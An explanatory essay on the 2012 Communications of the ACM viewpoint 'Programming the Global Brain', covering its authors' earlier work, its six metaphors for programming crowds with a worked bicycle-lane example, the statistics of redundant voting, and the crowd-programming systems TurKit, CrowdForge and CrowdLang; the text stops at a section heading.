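# Bernstein, Klein and Malone's "Programming the Global Brain" (2012)

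## The article and the problem it posed

*Programming the Global Brain* (2012), by Abraham Bernstein, Mark Klein and Thomas W. Malone, is a three-page opinion article about getting useful work out of very large numbers of people and computers connected by the internet. The authors propose treating all the people and computers on the planet as one problem-solving system, a "global brain", and ask what it would take to program it deliberately. They sketch six general ways a crowd can work and call for new operating systems, programming languages and engineering skills to go with them.

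"Programming the Global Brain" began as a working paper of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, dated November 2011. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published it in May 2012 (pages 41 to 43) as a Viewpoint, its label for opinion pieces. Minder (2012) announced the publication on the website of Bernstein's research group on 26 April, in *Programming the Global Brain published in the Communications of the ACM*, and included a film explaining the content. The article contains no experiments or data, so any support for its argument must come from the systems it cites and from Bernstein, Klein and Malone's earlier work.

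### Redesigning firms before programming crowds

In 2012 Bernstein was at the University of Zurich, and Klein and Malone were at MIT's Sloan School of Management. All three had worked on a related problem at MIT in the 1990s. Malone had studied applied mathematics and computer science and then taken a doctorate in psychology. In *Collective Intelligence*, a talk for the website Edge, Malone (2012) recalled writing on his college application that he wanted to help with the problems that arise when technology changes faster than society can adapt. He called this "pretty grandiose" for a 17-year-old. He took up one of those problems, how to organize work.

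Malone's Center for Coordination Science at MIT built the Process Handbook, an electronic library of how organizations do things. *Tools for inventing organizations* (Malone, Crowston and colleagues, 1999) described the project, and Bernstein and Klein were among the paper's twelve authors. By then the library held over 5,000 descriptions, ranging from an account of a Mexican beer factory to a general template for logistics.

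*The Process Recombinator* (Bernstein, Klein and Malone, 1999) describes a tool, built on this library, for inventing new business processes. To redesign hiring, for example, the user first reduces it to its core steps: identify the need, find candidates, select, make an offer, train and pay. For each step, the library lists variants from other organizations. A firm can select people by their education, by role-playing (as Cessna did with candidates for executive posts) or by attrition, as universities do when they admit everyone and fail many in the first year. The user marks the variants of interest, and the software lists every combination. A second part of the tool varies the links between steps, for example by making a headhunter's bonus depend on how well the recruit later performs. A third varies a whole activity along several dimensions at once. For training a new employee, the library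 offered four methods, three times, two places and three kinds of trainer, which makes 72 designs. The authors conceded that the tool could easily produce an overwhelming number of alternatives and that a person still had to choose among them.

They had only informal evidence that the method worked, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Before the software existed, one company with hiring troubles followed the method by hand, and the participants found it very effective. A bank later applied it to its nearly 100 processes for selling such things as travellers' cheques and precious metals. The 1999 work did establish a habit of thinking of an organization as structured like a program. In this view, specialized processes inherit steps from more general ones, much as classes do in object-oriented programming, and the designer states explicitly how one step depends on another. In "Programming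 the Global Brain", the parts of the program are strangers rather than departments and employees.

### Crowds for hire

By 2011 a programmer could write software that gave tasks to strangers. The best-known way to do this was through Mechanical Turk, an online market that Amazon opened in 2005 and named after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) described the typical job as labelling data, transcribing a recording or answering a survey for a few cents, and reported that the market would shut on 30 September 2026. Quinn and Bederson's *Human Computation* (2011), a survey that Bernstein and his co-authors drew on, put the pay for about 90% of the tasks at ten cents or less. The artist Aaron Koblin used the market to collect 10,000 drawings of sheep, paying two cents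 for each.

Crowdsourcing means taking a job that an employee would normally do and offering it to a large, open group of people, usually online. Human computation means using people for the steps of a computation that software cannot yet do well, under the direction of the program. Quinn and Bederson explain that human computation replaces computers with people, while crowdsourcing replaces regular workers with members of the public. Some systems do both. For example, people who translate sentences sent out by a program can be seen as replacing either a professional translator or translation software.

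The phrase "global brain" is older than the article, and the idea behind it was much more ambitious. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011) traces that idea through Herbert Spencer's view of society as an organism, H. G. Wells's plan for a permanent world encyclopedia and the priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's vision of a collective super-consciousness. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase in 1982. Bernstein, Klein and Malone use it without the metaphysics, because they find it "increasingly useful" to view people and computers this way. Their argument doesn't require the planet to be conscious or even to be much like a brain.

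### Success without a recipe

Bernstein and colleagues begin by claiming that Wikipedia and Google are stunning successes, but that most applications of this kind fail, or succeed only after long trial and error, and nobody understands very well why. They give no count of failures and cite no study, but the claim is plausible. *Crowdsourcing Systems on the World-Wide Web* (Doan, Ramakrishnan and Halevy, 2011), another survey Bernstein and colleagues used, mentions Wikia Search, which let volunteers build an open search engine by contributing code, suggesting pages and editing results. This approach sounds like the one that had worked for Wikipedia, yet the project had already disbanded.

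Wikipedia and Google are awkward examples of success to choose. Quinn and Bederson deny that either one is human computation. Wikipedia's contributors decide for themselves which articles to write, and a machine that chose its own tasks would not be a computer. Google ranks pages using links that people had made for their own reasons, in some cases before the ranking algorithm existed. So in the two best examples of the global brain at work, no program told anybody what to do. Either they are poor models for programming, or "programming" has to include setting up rules and rewards under which people produce something useful while doing what they want. Bernstein, Klein and Malone clearly intend the wider sense, and their account of how people differ from machines explains why they need it.

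### Motives, abilities and errors

Unlike a processor, which runs whatever it receives, people want a reason to do a task. Their reasons include money, fame, fun, altruism and a sense of community, a variety that Bernstein and colleagues call motivational diversity. The programmer has to design incentives that motivate people without leading them to game the system or damage it. Money is the easiest incentive to offer, but it gives anonymous workers a reason to cheat. Altruism works if people find the cause important. When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared on a sailing trip in 2007, over 12,000 volunteers searched some 560,000 satellite images for his boat but did not find it.

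Bernstein, Klein and Malone's own example is reCAPTCHA, which gets around the problem by using a motive that people already have. When scanning software cannot read a word in an old book or newspaper, the system shows an image of the word to someone who must prove they are human to enter a website. By typing the word to get in, the visitor also transcribes it. Nobody pays the visitor, who need not care about old newspapers. The solution is elegant but hard to repeat. Quinn and Bederson found few examples of such implicit work, because it is very difficult to match a useful task to something people already do.

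Cognitive diversity concerns what people are able to do. Computers differ in memory, speed and attached devices, and a scheduler can look these up. People differ along many more dimensions, and their strengths are, in the authors' words, "only incompletely understood at best". A program therefore has to assign tasks without full information about the abilities of the people who will do them. The authors give no example of this, but the Stardust@home project at Berkeley is a good one. Volunteers searched photographs for traces of tiny particles that a spacecraft had collected, a task too hard for the vision software of the time and for untrained people. The project dealt with the uncertainty about volunteers' abilities by requiring everyone to complete an online training course before contributing.

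The remaining difference is error diversity. With ordinary computers, engineers worry mostly about outright failure. Other errors tend to be repeatable and of only a few kinds, because millions of machines run copies of the same software. People make mistakes in a "bewildering and inconsistent variety" of ways, so checking their work calls for different methods. But so many people have time to spare, Bernstein and colleagues argue, that a programmer can give the same task to several of them and combine the answers, with a degree of redundancy that was once unthinkable.

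### What redundancy buys

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a wolf, and workers who each answer correctly 80% of the time. Ask five of them and accept the majority answer. The majority is right if three, four or all five are right. If the workers err independently of one another, the probability is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.94.

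The factors 10 and 5 are the number of ways that exactly three and exactly four of the five workers can be correct. Using five workers instead of one raises accuracy from 80% to 94%, for five times the wages. Three workers would give about 90%, seven about 97%, and with enough workers the error nearly disappears. Voting also identifies workers who repeatedly disagree with the others. In Quinn and Bederson's experience with Mechanical Turk, a few workers produced a large share of the bad work.

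The benefit of voting depends mostly on workers making their errors independently. Suppose that one photograph in ten shows a husky that every worker takes for a wolf, and that on the other nine each worker is right eight times in nine. Each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, so testing workers individually would reveal no change. A majority of five is now right almost 99% of the time on the nine ordinary photographs but always wrong on the husky, which makes it right 89% of the time overall. Adding more workers cannot raise that figure above 90%. If all the workers shared every error, five would be no more accurate than one. Voting can even reduce accuracy. On a question that each worker gets right only 40% of the time, five independent workers produce a correct majority just 32% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever way the crowd already leans.

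Bernstein, Klein and Malone introduce the variety of human error as a difficulty, but their remedy of asking several people depends on it. Asking five people helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, whereas running the same faulty program five times gives the same wrong answer each time.

### When the crowd goes wrong together

People may make the same mistake because they share a misconception or because they influence one another. Bernstein and colleagues list some ways this influence can go wrong when people work on interdependent problems. In groupthink, a group settles too early on a small part of the range of possible solutions. In balkanization, it splits into entrenched rival camps. In chaotic dynamics, people react to each other's reactions. The authors give the example of stock market bubbles and crashes. In a bubble, buyers treat a rising price as a reason to buy,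 which pushes the price up further. The authors call such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction between participants rather than from any one of them. They expect it to be worse in a global brain, where computers communicate in microseconds and the dependencies span the world.

They loosely attribute these failures to the three kinds of diversity, but groupthink looks more like a loss of diversity than a result of it. The common cause seems to be contact, since people who see and respond to each other's answers no longer err independently. Doan and colleagues accordingly advise anyone who wants a range of perspectives to recruit a diverse crowd whose members decide independently. This is sound advice for labelling photographs, but it helps less with writing an encyclopedia or designing an aircraft, where contributors have to build on each other's work. In those cases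 the programmer must accept the contact and try to manage its effects. Replacing bad workers will not solve the problem, because every worker may be behaving sensibly.

Malone had some evidence that how people interact matters. He and his collaborators gave about 200 groups of two to five people laboratory tasks such as brainstorming, planning a shopping trip and building with Lego. Some groups did consistently better across the tasks, and the intelligence of the individual members predicted this only moderately. On average, groups did worse when one person dominated the conversation and better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. These are correlations from small groups, and thousands of strangers online may behave quite differently, but the results fit Malone's remark that collective stupidity is just as possible as collective intelligence.

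### Why the authors were in a hurry

Bernstein, Klein and Malone end the article with a "call to arms". They write that the world faces "existential threats of unprecedented seriousness", giving the environment as their example, and also large opportunities for scientific and social progress. They believe that how well the world responds to both will depend on how well and how soon people learn to program the global brain. They do not mention risks from artificial intelligence. Malone was already applying the idea to the environmental threat through his Climate CoLab, an online platform where people jointly write proposals on climate change. It had almost 4,000 members by November 2012, and the winners of its annual contests had presented their ideas at the United Nations and on Capitol Hill.

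## Six ways to program a crowd, and what they would require

Bernstein, Klein and Malone think programmers first need better pictures of how people and computers can work together. They offer six, which they call programming metaphors. These draw on a short list of patterns Malone had worked out with two other colleagues.

In *Harnessing Crowds*, Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009) sorted nearly 250 web-based examples of collective intelligence, some of which they gathered by paying Mechanical Turk workers as little as three cents per example. *Programming the Global Brain* cites the 2010 magazine version, *The Collective Intelligence Genome*, from MIT Sloan Management Review. Both versions classify the examples by whether the crowd creates or decides something, and whether its members act independently or depend on one another.

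The answers give four patterns. People who create separate items produce a collection, such as the videos on YouTube. If the items have to fit together, as the modules of Linux do, the work is a collaboration. Wikipedia is a collection of articles, each of which is a collaboration among its editors. A crowd can also make a group decision that binds everyone, as in an election, or its members can decide individually, as when YouTube viewers see what is popular and then watch what they like.

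The patterns describe systems that already exist. The metaphors add an account of what the programmer would have to specify. Bernstein and colleagues give each one only a few sentences, so it helps to follow a single problem through all six. Suppose that a city has money for 50 kilometres of bicycle lanes and wants a crowd to help plan them. (The case is an invented illustration and does not come from the article.)

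### One city, six programs

In an idea ecology, people propose ideas and copy, alter and combine one another's, while some rule selects the best, much as in biological evolution. The programmer invites entries and supplies a fitness function, a rule for scoring them. The article's example is a series of contests in MATLAB, MathWorks's programming language. Electronic Design's *Matlab Contest Builds On The Best* describes one about getting a boat home, using wind rather than the motor where possible. Nobody could change an entry after submitting it, but anyone could base a new entry on it, which counted as an improvement only if it scored better.

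For the bicycle lanes, the city might publish a program that scores each map by the number of daily trips people could make entirely on the lanes, and rejects any map with more than 50 kilometres of them. Residents would take the leading map, reroute a lane and resubmit it. The crowd would optimize whatever the program counts. If a poor district records few bicycle trips because its roads are dangerous, then even if every contestant plays fair, the winning map may well leave that district out.

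A web of dependencies suits problems whose parts constrain one another. The programmer divides the problem and decides how to detect and settle conflicts between the partial solutions. Here the city might give each district to a different group. Software would compare their maps and flag a lane that ends abruptly at a district boundary, or a total length over the limit. Someone would still have to decide which group must change its map.

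*Programming the Global Brain* gives the example of the Boeing 777's digital pre-assembly, in which engineers fitted the aircraft together on screen before anyone built it. According to *Reverse engineering*, an article on the project, 238 teams worked this way and could easily correct parts that collided or didn't line up. *Boeing 777*, a case study, reports that engineering change requests fell from 6,000 to 600 compared with the methods used for two earlier Boeing aircraft. However, a Boeing manager told Machine Design that about 20% of the hydraulic tubes still met some interference in the first fuselage. The example also differs from a global brain because team members shared a location and worked on one company's project. Boeing could order a team to move a pipe, an authority that a city doesn't have over volunteers who like the map they've drawn.

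The intellectual supply chain is the metaphor closest to ordinary programming. The programmer specifies in advance a sequence of tasks and the information that passes from each to the next. The paper's examples are TurKit and CrowdForge, which applied the idea to writing and editing articles. The city's program could send photographs of streets to paid workers, who would estimate the width and mark parked cars. It would then send the wide streets to other workers to draw routes, and the routes to a third group to look for dangerous junctions. This is a good way to survey 2,000 streets but a poor way to settle whether a street should lose its parking, because the workers only answer the questions that the programmer thought of.

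Collaborative deliberation is meant for such disputes. The programmer sets rules for raising issues, listing possible solutions, criticizing them and choosing among them. One resident might ask what to do about parking on the high street. Others would propose removing it from one side or moving the lane to a parallel road, and add arguments for and against each option. The programmer would also need rules for who may vote and when the argument stops.

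The city could instead hand the job to a radically fluid virtual organization, in which people form a team for one task and disband when it is done. The programmer writes the requirements and chooses among the teams that offer to do the work. The article's examples are oDesk and Elance, online markets for freelance work. A traffic engineer in Lisbon, a mapmaker in Nairobi and a local interviewer might work together for six weeks. The city would need to know what it wanted and how to recognize a good bid, but not how the team would do the work.

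In a multi-user game, play produces useful results, sometimes without the players intending them. The programmer specifies the rules and rewards. In Foldit, players fold a protein on screen for points, and scientists can use the shapes they find. The city could release a simulation of its streets, give each player 50 kilometres of cycle lane to place, and award points for getting commuters to work quickly and unhurt. It would have to watch for players exploiting flaws in the simulation. For example, if the simulated cyclists never tired, players would soon learn to route them over steep hills.

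### Klein's argument maps

Bernstein and colleagues name a system for each of the six metaphors except deliberation, although Klein had been building a deliberation system for years. Klein's *The MIT Collaboratorium* (2007) describes a website, later renamed the Deliberatorium, for arguing about problems such as climate change. Users fill in a map with issues, ideas for resolving them, and arguments for and against. Each point should appear only once, where it logically belongs, so repeating it gives it no extra weight. Users who disagree with an entry must add a counter-argument rather than weaken the entry. Experienced users act as editors and keep the map in order, and the community rates entries and votes on ideas.

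Klein acknowledged that the main uncertainty was whether thousands of users would draw the map themselves. Earlier tools of this kind had mostly served small meetings in which a trained facilitator drew it, and the online versions had involved about ten people at a time. Choosing among the ideas is also hard, even with a perfect map. If a map has ten separate issues with ten ideas each, and the community may adopt any combination of ideas, then each issue has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes and the whole map has 1,024¹⁰, or more than 10³⁰. Voting on the issues one by one avoids that search but may miss the best plan, because the choices interact. For instance, if the city's residents vote for lanes with concrete kerbs, they may no longer be able to afford the long network they chose in another vote.

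The later evidence is more about manners than decisions. Klein and Majdoubi's *The medium is the message* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which over 400 people discussed eight newspaper articles in an ordinary forum and a similar group discussed the same articles in the Deliberatorium. Neither platform had moderators. Software rated each post's toxicity, or how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.19 in the forum and 0.14 in the Deliberatorium, and highly toxic posts were twice as common in the forum. Klein and Majdoubi's explanation is that people in a forum must shout to be noticed as new posts pile up, while a map keeps every point visible. The difference is statistically solid, but both groups were fairly polite, and Klein acknowledges that the software misses sarcasm.

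In a field test closer to the intended use, Klein, Spada and Paulson invited supporters of a large political party to propose reforms to a national electoral law. Participants found the argument map less intuitive than a forum, but they were about as active with it, interacted more and were more respectful. So the rules of a discussion do change how people behave in it, which must be true if crowds can be programmed. Neither experiment shows that the groups with maps reached better conclusions.

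### Choosing among the metaphors

The six metaphors are not clearly separated. Bernstein and colleagues describe an idea ecology as a way of soliciting collections, in which people are supposed to create items independently, but the MATLAB contestants built on one another's code. Malone's Climate CoLab, the platform for proposals on climate change, is even harder to classify.

*Putting the Pieces Back Together Again*, by Malone, Nickerson and colleagues, describes how the Climate CoLab worked in 2015, when it had over 50,000 members. Fifteen basic contests covered topics such as buildings and energy supply. In six regional contests, entrants combined basic proposals into a plan for a region such as China or Europe, and in a global contest they combined regional plans into one for the world. Expert judges chose finalists and prizewinners, and members voted for a separate award. The judges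 also divided 10,000 points among the best global plans, and each plan's authors had to share their points with the people whose work they had used. The winning plan earned 6,000 points. Its authors kept 300, and the other 5,700 went to the proposals it included.

People did build on strangers' work. Entrants reused 191 proposals in larger ones, 40% of them more than once, and in 72% of cases the borrowed proposal came from a team that shared no members with the borrowing team. The quality of the results is less certain. Judges gave the eight combined plans that reached the finals about the same marks as the basic ones, roughly three out of four, but eight is a small sample, and a good mark doesn't show that a plan would reduce emissions.

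Climate CoLab fits several of the metaphors at once. It selects among competing ideas, as an ecology does, and Malone and colleagues modelled it on manufacturers' supply chains. Its entrants had to manage dependencies, since a plan that needs a global carbon tax cannot include another that rules the tax out. Its judges and voters criticized entries and chose among them, as in a deliberation. Bernstein, Klein and Malone could fairly say that they never presented the metaphors as exclusive. A system can use several of them, as a program can use both loops and recursion, and the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence describes the underlying patterns as things to combine and recombine.

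The article doesn't explain how a programmer with a new problem should choose among the patterns. Malone and colleagues had partly answered that question in 2009 with a table of conditions for each pattern. A collection works if people can do the pieces mostly independently, and a contest works if one or a few good solutions are enough. Collaboration suits work whose pieces depend on each other, if there is a satisfactory way to manage the dependencies. Voting suits a decision that binds everyone and needs the crowd's commitment. Averaging suits estimates of a number, as long as the crowd has no systematic bias.

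These conditions help less than one would hope with the bicycle lanes. Lanes on neighbouring streets depend on each other, which suggests a collaboration. But if each contribution is a complete map of the city, the contributions are independent and the city needs only one, which suggests a contest. The choice depends on what the programmer counts as one piece of work, and deciding that is already a large part of the design. The conditions are also untested as predictions. The researchers checked informally whether students and managers found the categories clear, but not whether systems that meet the conditions succeed more often.

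### An operating system for people

Programming a crowd requires finding people, whatever metaphor is used. An ordinary operating system allocates processor time, memory and disk space among programs, so programmers don't have to write code to do it. Bernstein and colleagues want a social operating system that would also recruit people and assign them to tasks. It would need fast, reliable ways to handle contracts, payments and other incentives, and a way to match large numbers of tasks to suitable people, such as a market. At the time, each developer had to solve these problems largely alone. Mechanical Turk handled posting and payment for small jobs but fell far short of a social operating system.

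The case for shared infrastructure is strong where one competent worker will do as well as another. To survey the streets, the city's program could request 200 people who can judge widths from photographs, and a market could supply them. To deliberate about the bicycle lanes, the city needs the people who will live with them, including drivers who don't want them, and a market has no obvious way to provide a fair sample of those people. Motives, which MIT Sloan Management Review groups as money, love and glory, are also hard to share between programs. A payment system can serve any number of them, but a volunteer's affection for Wikipedia, or standing among its editors, does not transfer to a project about bicycle lanes. "Programming the Global Brain" allows for "other motivational elements" besides payment but does not say how a common system would supply them.

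### How much to spell out

Conventional programming languages require the programmer to describe every step. Bernstein and colleagues think this is often a bad fit for people, and they call for languages that cover a "specificity frontier", a range of detail in how a task is defined. They describe three points along it.

At the most specific end, a program gives people micro-tasks, such as "Is there a parked car in this photograph?", and links them into a workflow. In the middle, it sets a goal and some limits but leaves the method open. The city might ask for any network of up to 50 kilometres that passes within 400 metres of every school. At the far end, the program gives only an incomplete goal, such as "make cycling safer", and the crowd has to work out what that means as well as how to do it.

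The idea comes from Bernstein's work on office software. The article cites his conference paper *How can cooperative work tools support dynamic group process?* (2000), from the same year as his MIT doctoral thesis, *Populating the specificity frontier*, which Malone supervised. In the thesis, Bernstein observed that most information systems either automated a fixed process and were hard to change or, like email, could support almost any process but gave no particular help with any. He proposed software, and built a prototype, to support work at many points between these extremes and let users move back and forth as their needs changed.

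Moving from vague goals to precise ones matters as much as the range itself. The city could start with "make cycling safer", let residents argue until they agree on some limits, and then turn the surveying into micro-tasks. Each step makes the work easier to check, because the program defines more exactly what counts as done. But the programmer can write the detailed version only after someone has understood the problem. Vague instructions are also harder for strangers on a website to interpret than for employees, who know the firm and can ask a colleague what the boss meant. A language that permits incomplete goals would therefore need some way for the crowd to ask questions.

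Bernstein, Klein and Malone also want new building blocks. Ordinary programming languages have loops and recursion, and a language for the global brain might add group decisions, contests and collaborative steps. They cite CrowdLang, from Bernstein's own group, as a beginning. While a loop needs little more than a step to repeat and a condition for stopping, a contest needs a task, a prize, a deadline, a way to pick the winner and a plan for what happens if nobody enters.

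### Debugging a crowd

The remaining call is for new engineering skills. Programmers would have to become organizational or even "societal architects" who think about motives, coalitions and emergent behaviour. They would also have to replace command-and-control, in which someone at the top assigns and checks the work, with what Malone calls cultivating and coordinating in *The Future of Work* (2004). A city planner who cultivates, for example, might notice that the shopkeepers and cyclists have stopped reading each other's arguments and ask them to plan a street together, rather than telling each district group what to draw.

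Bernstein and colleagues add that programmers will need to rethink what "testing" and "debugging" mean, but they do not suggest new meanings. To debug ordinary software, a programmer reproduces the fault, finds the code responsible, changes it and runs the program again. Each of these steps is in doubt with a crowd. The same people will not behave the same way twice, partly because they remember the first time, and changing the rules may change who takes part.

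Malone and colleagues describe the Schaumburg Flyers, a minor-league baseball team near Chicago that let anyone vote online on decisions managers and coaches usually make. The team had a very disappointing season, and many people suspected that supporters of rival teams had voted for bad moves on purpose. Ebbsfleet United, an English football club with a similar scheme, let only its 30,000 owners vote. Such a restriction would guard against sabotage, but nobody had shown that sabotage caused the Flyers' bad season. They might also have lost with honest voters or with their usual managers in charge. Finding out would have meant comparing seasons or teams under different voting rules, which is closer to a field experiment in social science than to normal programming work.

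"Programming the Global Brain" is a three-page call for research that presents all three fronts as open problems, so it would be unfair to expect a finished method. But debugging deserves more weight than a single item on the list, because Bernstein, Klein and Malone complain that successful systems emerge only after long trial and error. A programmer with all six metaphors, a social operating system and a suitable language would have many more things to try, but would still need a way to learn why one of them had failed.

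## Four systems that programmed crowds

Between 2010 and 2016, researchers built several systems that let a programmer coordinate a crowd's work through code. Bernstein and colleagues cite two of them, TurKit and CrowdForge, as examples of the intellectual supply chain. Bernstein's group in Zurich built two more, CrowdLang and PPLib, and tried to put some of the article's ideas into practice with them.

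### TurKit: a person as a function call

TurKit (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) lets a program give work to a person the way it calls a function, by passing some input and getting back a result. It extends JavaScript with commands such as "prompt", which posts a question on Mechanical Turk and returns a worker's answer, and "vote", which has several workers choose between options. In one script of about a dozen lines, five people in turn suggest what is fun to see in New York, each seeing the ideas so far, and workers then compare the ideas in pairs to sort them.

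People are slow, so a script that involves hundreds of workers may run for days. If the computer restarts or the program hits a bug during that time, the script loses its progress, and starting again would mean paying a second time for every answer already collected.

TurKit handles this with a method called crash-and-rerun, which makes the script seem to the programmer to be merely waiting for answers. The programmer marks each expensive step with the word "once". When the script first reaches such a step, it posts the task and stops if no answer has arrived. A little later, TurKit runs the whole script again from the first line, taking the answers to completed steps from a database, so the script soon gets back to where it stopped. If the new answer has arrived, the script continues. Otherwise, it stops again.

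A TurKit script must do the same things in the same order on every run. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item at random and compares all the others with it. If the second run picked a different item, TurKit would match the stored answers to the wrong questions, so it has to store the random choices too. Users often missed this rule, and Little and colleagues eventually made the random-number function return the same numbers on every run automatically.

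Crash-and-rerun also helps with debugging, a problem that "Programming the Global Brain" left open. A programmer can add a line to a part of the script that has already run, rerun it for free and see where things went wrong. Anyone who has the code and the database can replay a whole experiment without hiring workers. The replay reproduces a fault exactly, because the database stores the workers' answers. It can't show how the same workers would have answered a better question, so testing a repair still costs money.

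TurKit's voting command is a small example of how a program can improve on plain redundancy. It buys three votes, then adds more only until one option has three, instead of always buying five. The winner is the same as in a full vote of five. If workers are right 80% of the time and err independently, the first three agree in 52% of cases, a fourth vote settles another 33%, and only 15% need a fifth. The average is 3 × 0.52 + 4 × 0.33 + 5 × 0.15 ≈ 3.6 votes, with the same 94% accuracy as five.

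Little and colleagues used voting inside a longer process for describing pictures. In outline, the program is:

```
text = a first worker's description
repeat several times:
    new = another worker's attempt to improve text
    if voters prefer new to text:
        text = new
```

The first worker described a photograph of lightning in one short sentence that mentioned a blue sky, a tree and a building. The second described the tree and building as silhouettes, and four of five voters preferred the change. The third added a mention of a few white clouds and won all five votes. The fourth removed the buildings and trees and praised the picture as a "wonderful capture of the nature". Only one voter liked that version, so the program discarded it. Two more rounds produced a three-sentence description that included the colour of the sky and the many arms of the lightning.

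The process filtered out a bad contribution without anyone in charge. It also lost the mention of the clouds, because voters compare whole descriptions and cannot keep the best part of each. The final text still spelled "lightning" two ways. Little and colleagues noticed that most successful improvements simply made the text longer, and that later workers tended to keep the style of earlier ones.

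That dependence on earlier workers mattered more when the task was to decipher a blurred passage. After twelve rounds, the workers had deciphered a passage about television with only one wrong word. But a poor early guess could mislead all the later workers, since each started from the previous worker's reading.

Little and colleagues analysed 20 scripts, which paid a total of $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work, or about 1.2 cents each. The first answer to a one-cent task took four minutes on average, while the largest script took under 11 seconds to rerun, so the constant restarting added little delay. Restarting would become a problem for a program meant to run indefinitely, because its list of stored steps would keep growing. These figures show that the tool worked, but not that a chain of workers writes better than one person paid the same total.

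### CrowdForge: dividing up an article

Aniket Kittur, Boris Smus and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran that comparison in 2011 with CrowdForge. They borrowed its design from MapReduce, a method for spreading a large calculation over many computers. Smus describes three kinds of task. A partition splits one problem into many, a map does one small unit of work, and a reduce combines many results into one. The programmer writes a template for each task and specifies how the results flow between them. Unusually, a worker can do the partitioning, so the programmer doesn't need to know the pieces in advance.

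The test was to write an encyclopedia article about New York City. In the partition step, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "history" and "getting around". For each heading, the program then asked several workers for one fact each, with a link to its source. Another worker turned those facts into a paragraph, and the software joined the paragraphs in sequence. Kittur and colleagues separated collecting facts from writing because they thought that researching and writing even one paragraph was too much for people used to tasks that paid a few cents.

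They produced five articles in this way. The articles averaged 658 words, and each took an average of 36 tasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, they paid eight workers $3.05 each to write the whole article alone, and those articles averaged 393 words. Fifteen other workers then rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts, its spelling and grammar, its structure, and how much they liked it. The group articles scored 4.01 on average and the individual ones 3.75. The entry in Simple English Wikipedia, a plain-language edition, scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality.

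The quarter-point gap between the five articles and the eight is small and only just statistically significant (p = .05). The ratings also reflect readers' impressions rather than a check of the facts. Still, the crowd's articles were at least as good as one person's work, even though coordinating three dozen strangers could easily have made them worse. The weak point was the outline, which only one worker wrote. In one of the five articles, a bad outline spoiled the steps that followed.

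Kittur and colleagues looked for a remedy in a separate experiment. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty others each received three of these outlines and combined parts of them into a new one, without adding anything. When judges compared an original with a merged outline, they chose the merged one 61% of the time. Seven of the originals won 35% or fewer of their comparisons, while no merged outline did that badly. The best original won 74% of its comparisons and the best merged outline won 90%. A vote could at most have picked the best original, so merging kept something that TurKit's voters, who had to accept or reject a whole text, would have lost. But merging requires workers willing to read three outlines, which takes more effort than clicking to vote.

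Dividing the work mattered even more for a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed criteria such as safety, another listed models, and others filled in the table cell by cell. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. No worker would make such a table alone, even though Kittur and colleagues offered more than they had paid the whole group.

They then tried to turn a paper in the journal *Science* about how social influence makes songs popular into a newspaper story, though they expected the attempt might fail. With two journalists, they broke the job into 31 kinds of task, which took 262 pieces of work and cost about $100. Reading the whole paper and naming its most important finding was too hard for the workers. They did better when given only the abstract, along with an example of another abstract and the opening sentences a journalist might write from it. Four raters,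 including a professional journalist and the paper's lead author, scored the openings from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7. Descriptions of the research itself did worse, from 1.8 to 4.4.

The lead author thought it important that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular, but none of the openings or descriptions mentioned this. The author added that many real reporters had missed it too. But the omission is consistent with the design, since a worker who sees only one part of a paper is unlikely to notice what matters about the whole, and a final worker who only joins the parts together cannot add it.

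### CrowdLang: swapping the patterns

In TurKit and CrowdForge, the programmer still had to invent the process. Patrick Minder and Bernstein wanted programmers to start from processes that had already worked. Their *CrowdLang* (2011) proposes a language in which the programmer models the whole process by combining known patterns of interaction, which might include a contest or repeated improvement. The system then runs the model. The programmer can try a different design by replacing one pattern and keeping the rest, much as the Process Recombinator had let a firm replace one way of selecting staff with another.

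Minder and Bernstein tested the programming language in 2012 by using it to translate German into English. Software made a first translation, and workers who knew only one of the two languages improved it. Such workers are far easier to find than translators, and a person who reads only English can often tell what a clumsy sentence was meant to say. But they can miss errors in sentences that read well. If the software drops a "not" and produces "The law does apply to tenants", a worker who doesn't know German has no reason to suspect a mistake.

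The experiment involved 1,918 people and produced more than 30 translated pages an hour. The translations were significantly better than those from the translation software alone, both in adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and in fluency (how natural the English is). The best design was a new pattern that Minder and Bernstein called a staged contest with pruning. The competition runs in rounds and weaker versions drop out, so later work goes into the more promising ones. Because the patterns were interchangeable, the researchers could compare this design with the others on the same job, the sort of systematic search that Bernstein, Klein and Malone had found missing.

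Minder and Bernstein also reported that the translation came to about 75% of the professional standard on METEOR, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference version by a human translator. The measure looks for matching words. Precision, P, is the share of the translation's words that have a match in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that have a match in the translation. In METEOR's original form, the score is

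10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³),

where m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form, so a scrambled order costs marks. Suppose the professional wrote "The meeting was postponed until Monday" and the crowd "The meeting was put off until Monday". Five words match, in two runs, so P is 5/7, R is 5/6 and the score is about 0.79, although nothing is wrong with the crowd's sentence. If the professional wrote "The law does not apply to tenants" and the crowd lost the "not", six words match in two runs and the score is 0.85, although the meaning is now the opposite.

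A second professional translator would not have scored 100% on METEOR, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the text was wrong. METEOR is useful for ranking many versions of a long text with little effort, but the gains in adequacy and fluency are better evidence that the crowd helped.

### CrowdOS and a novel in four hours

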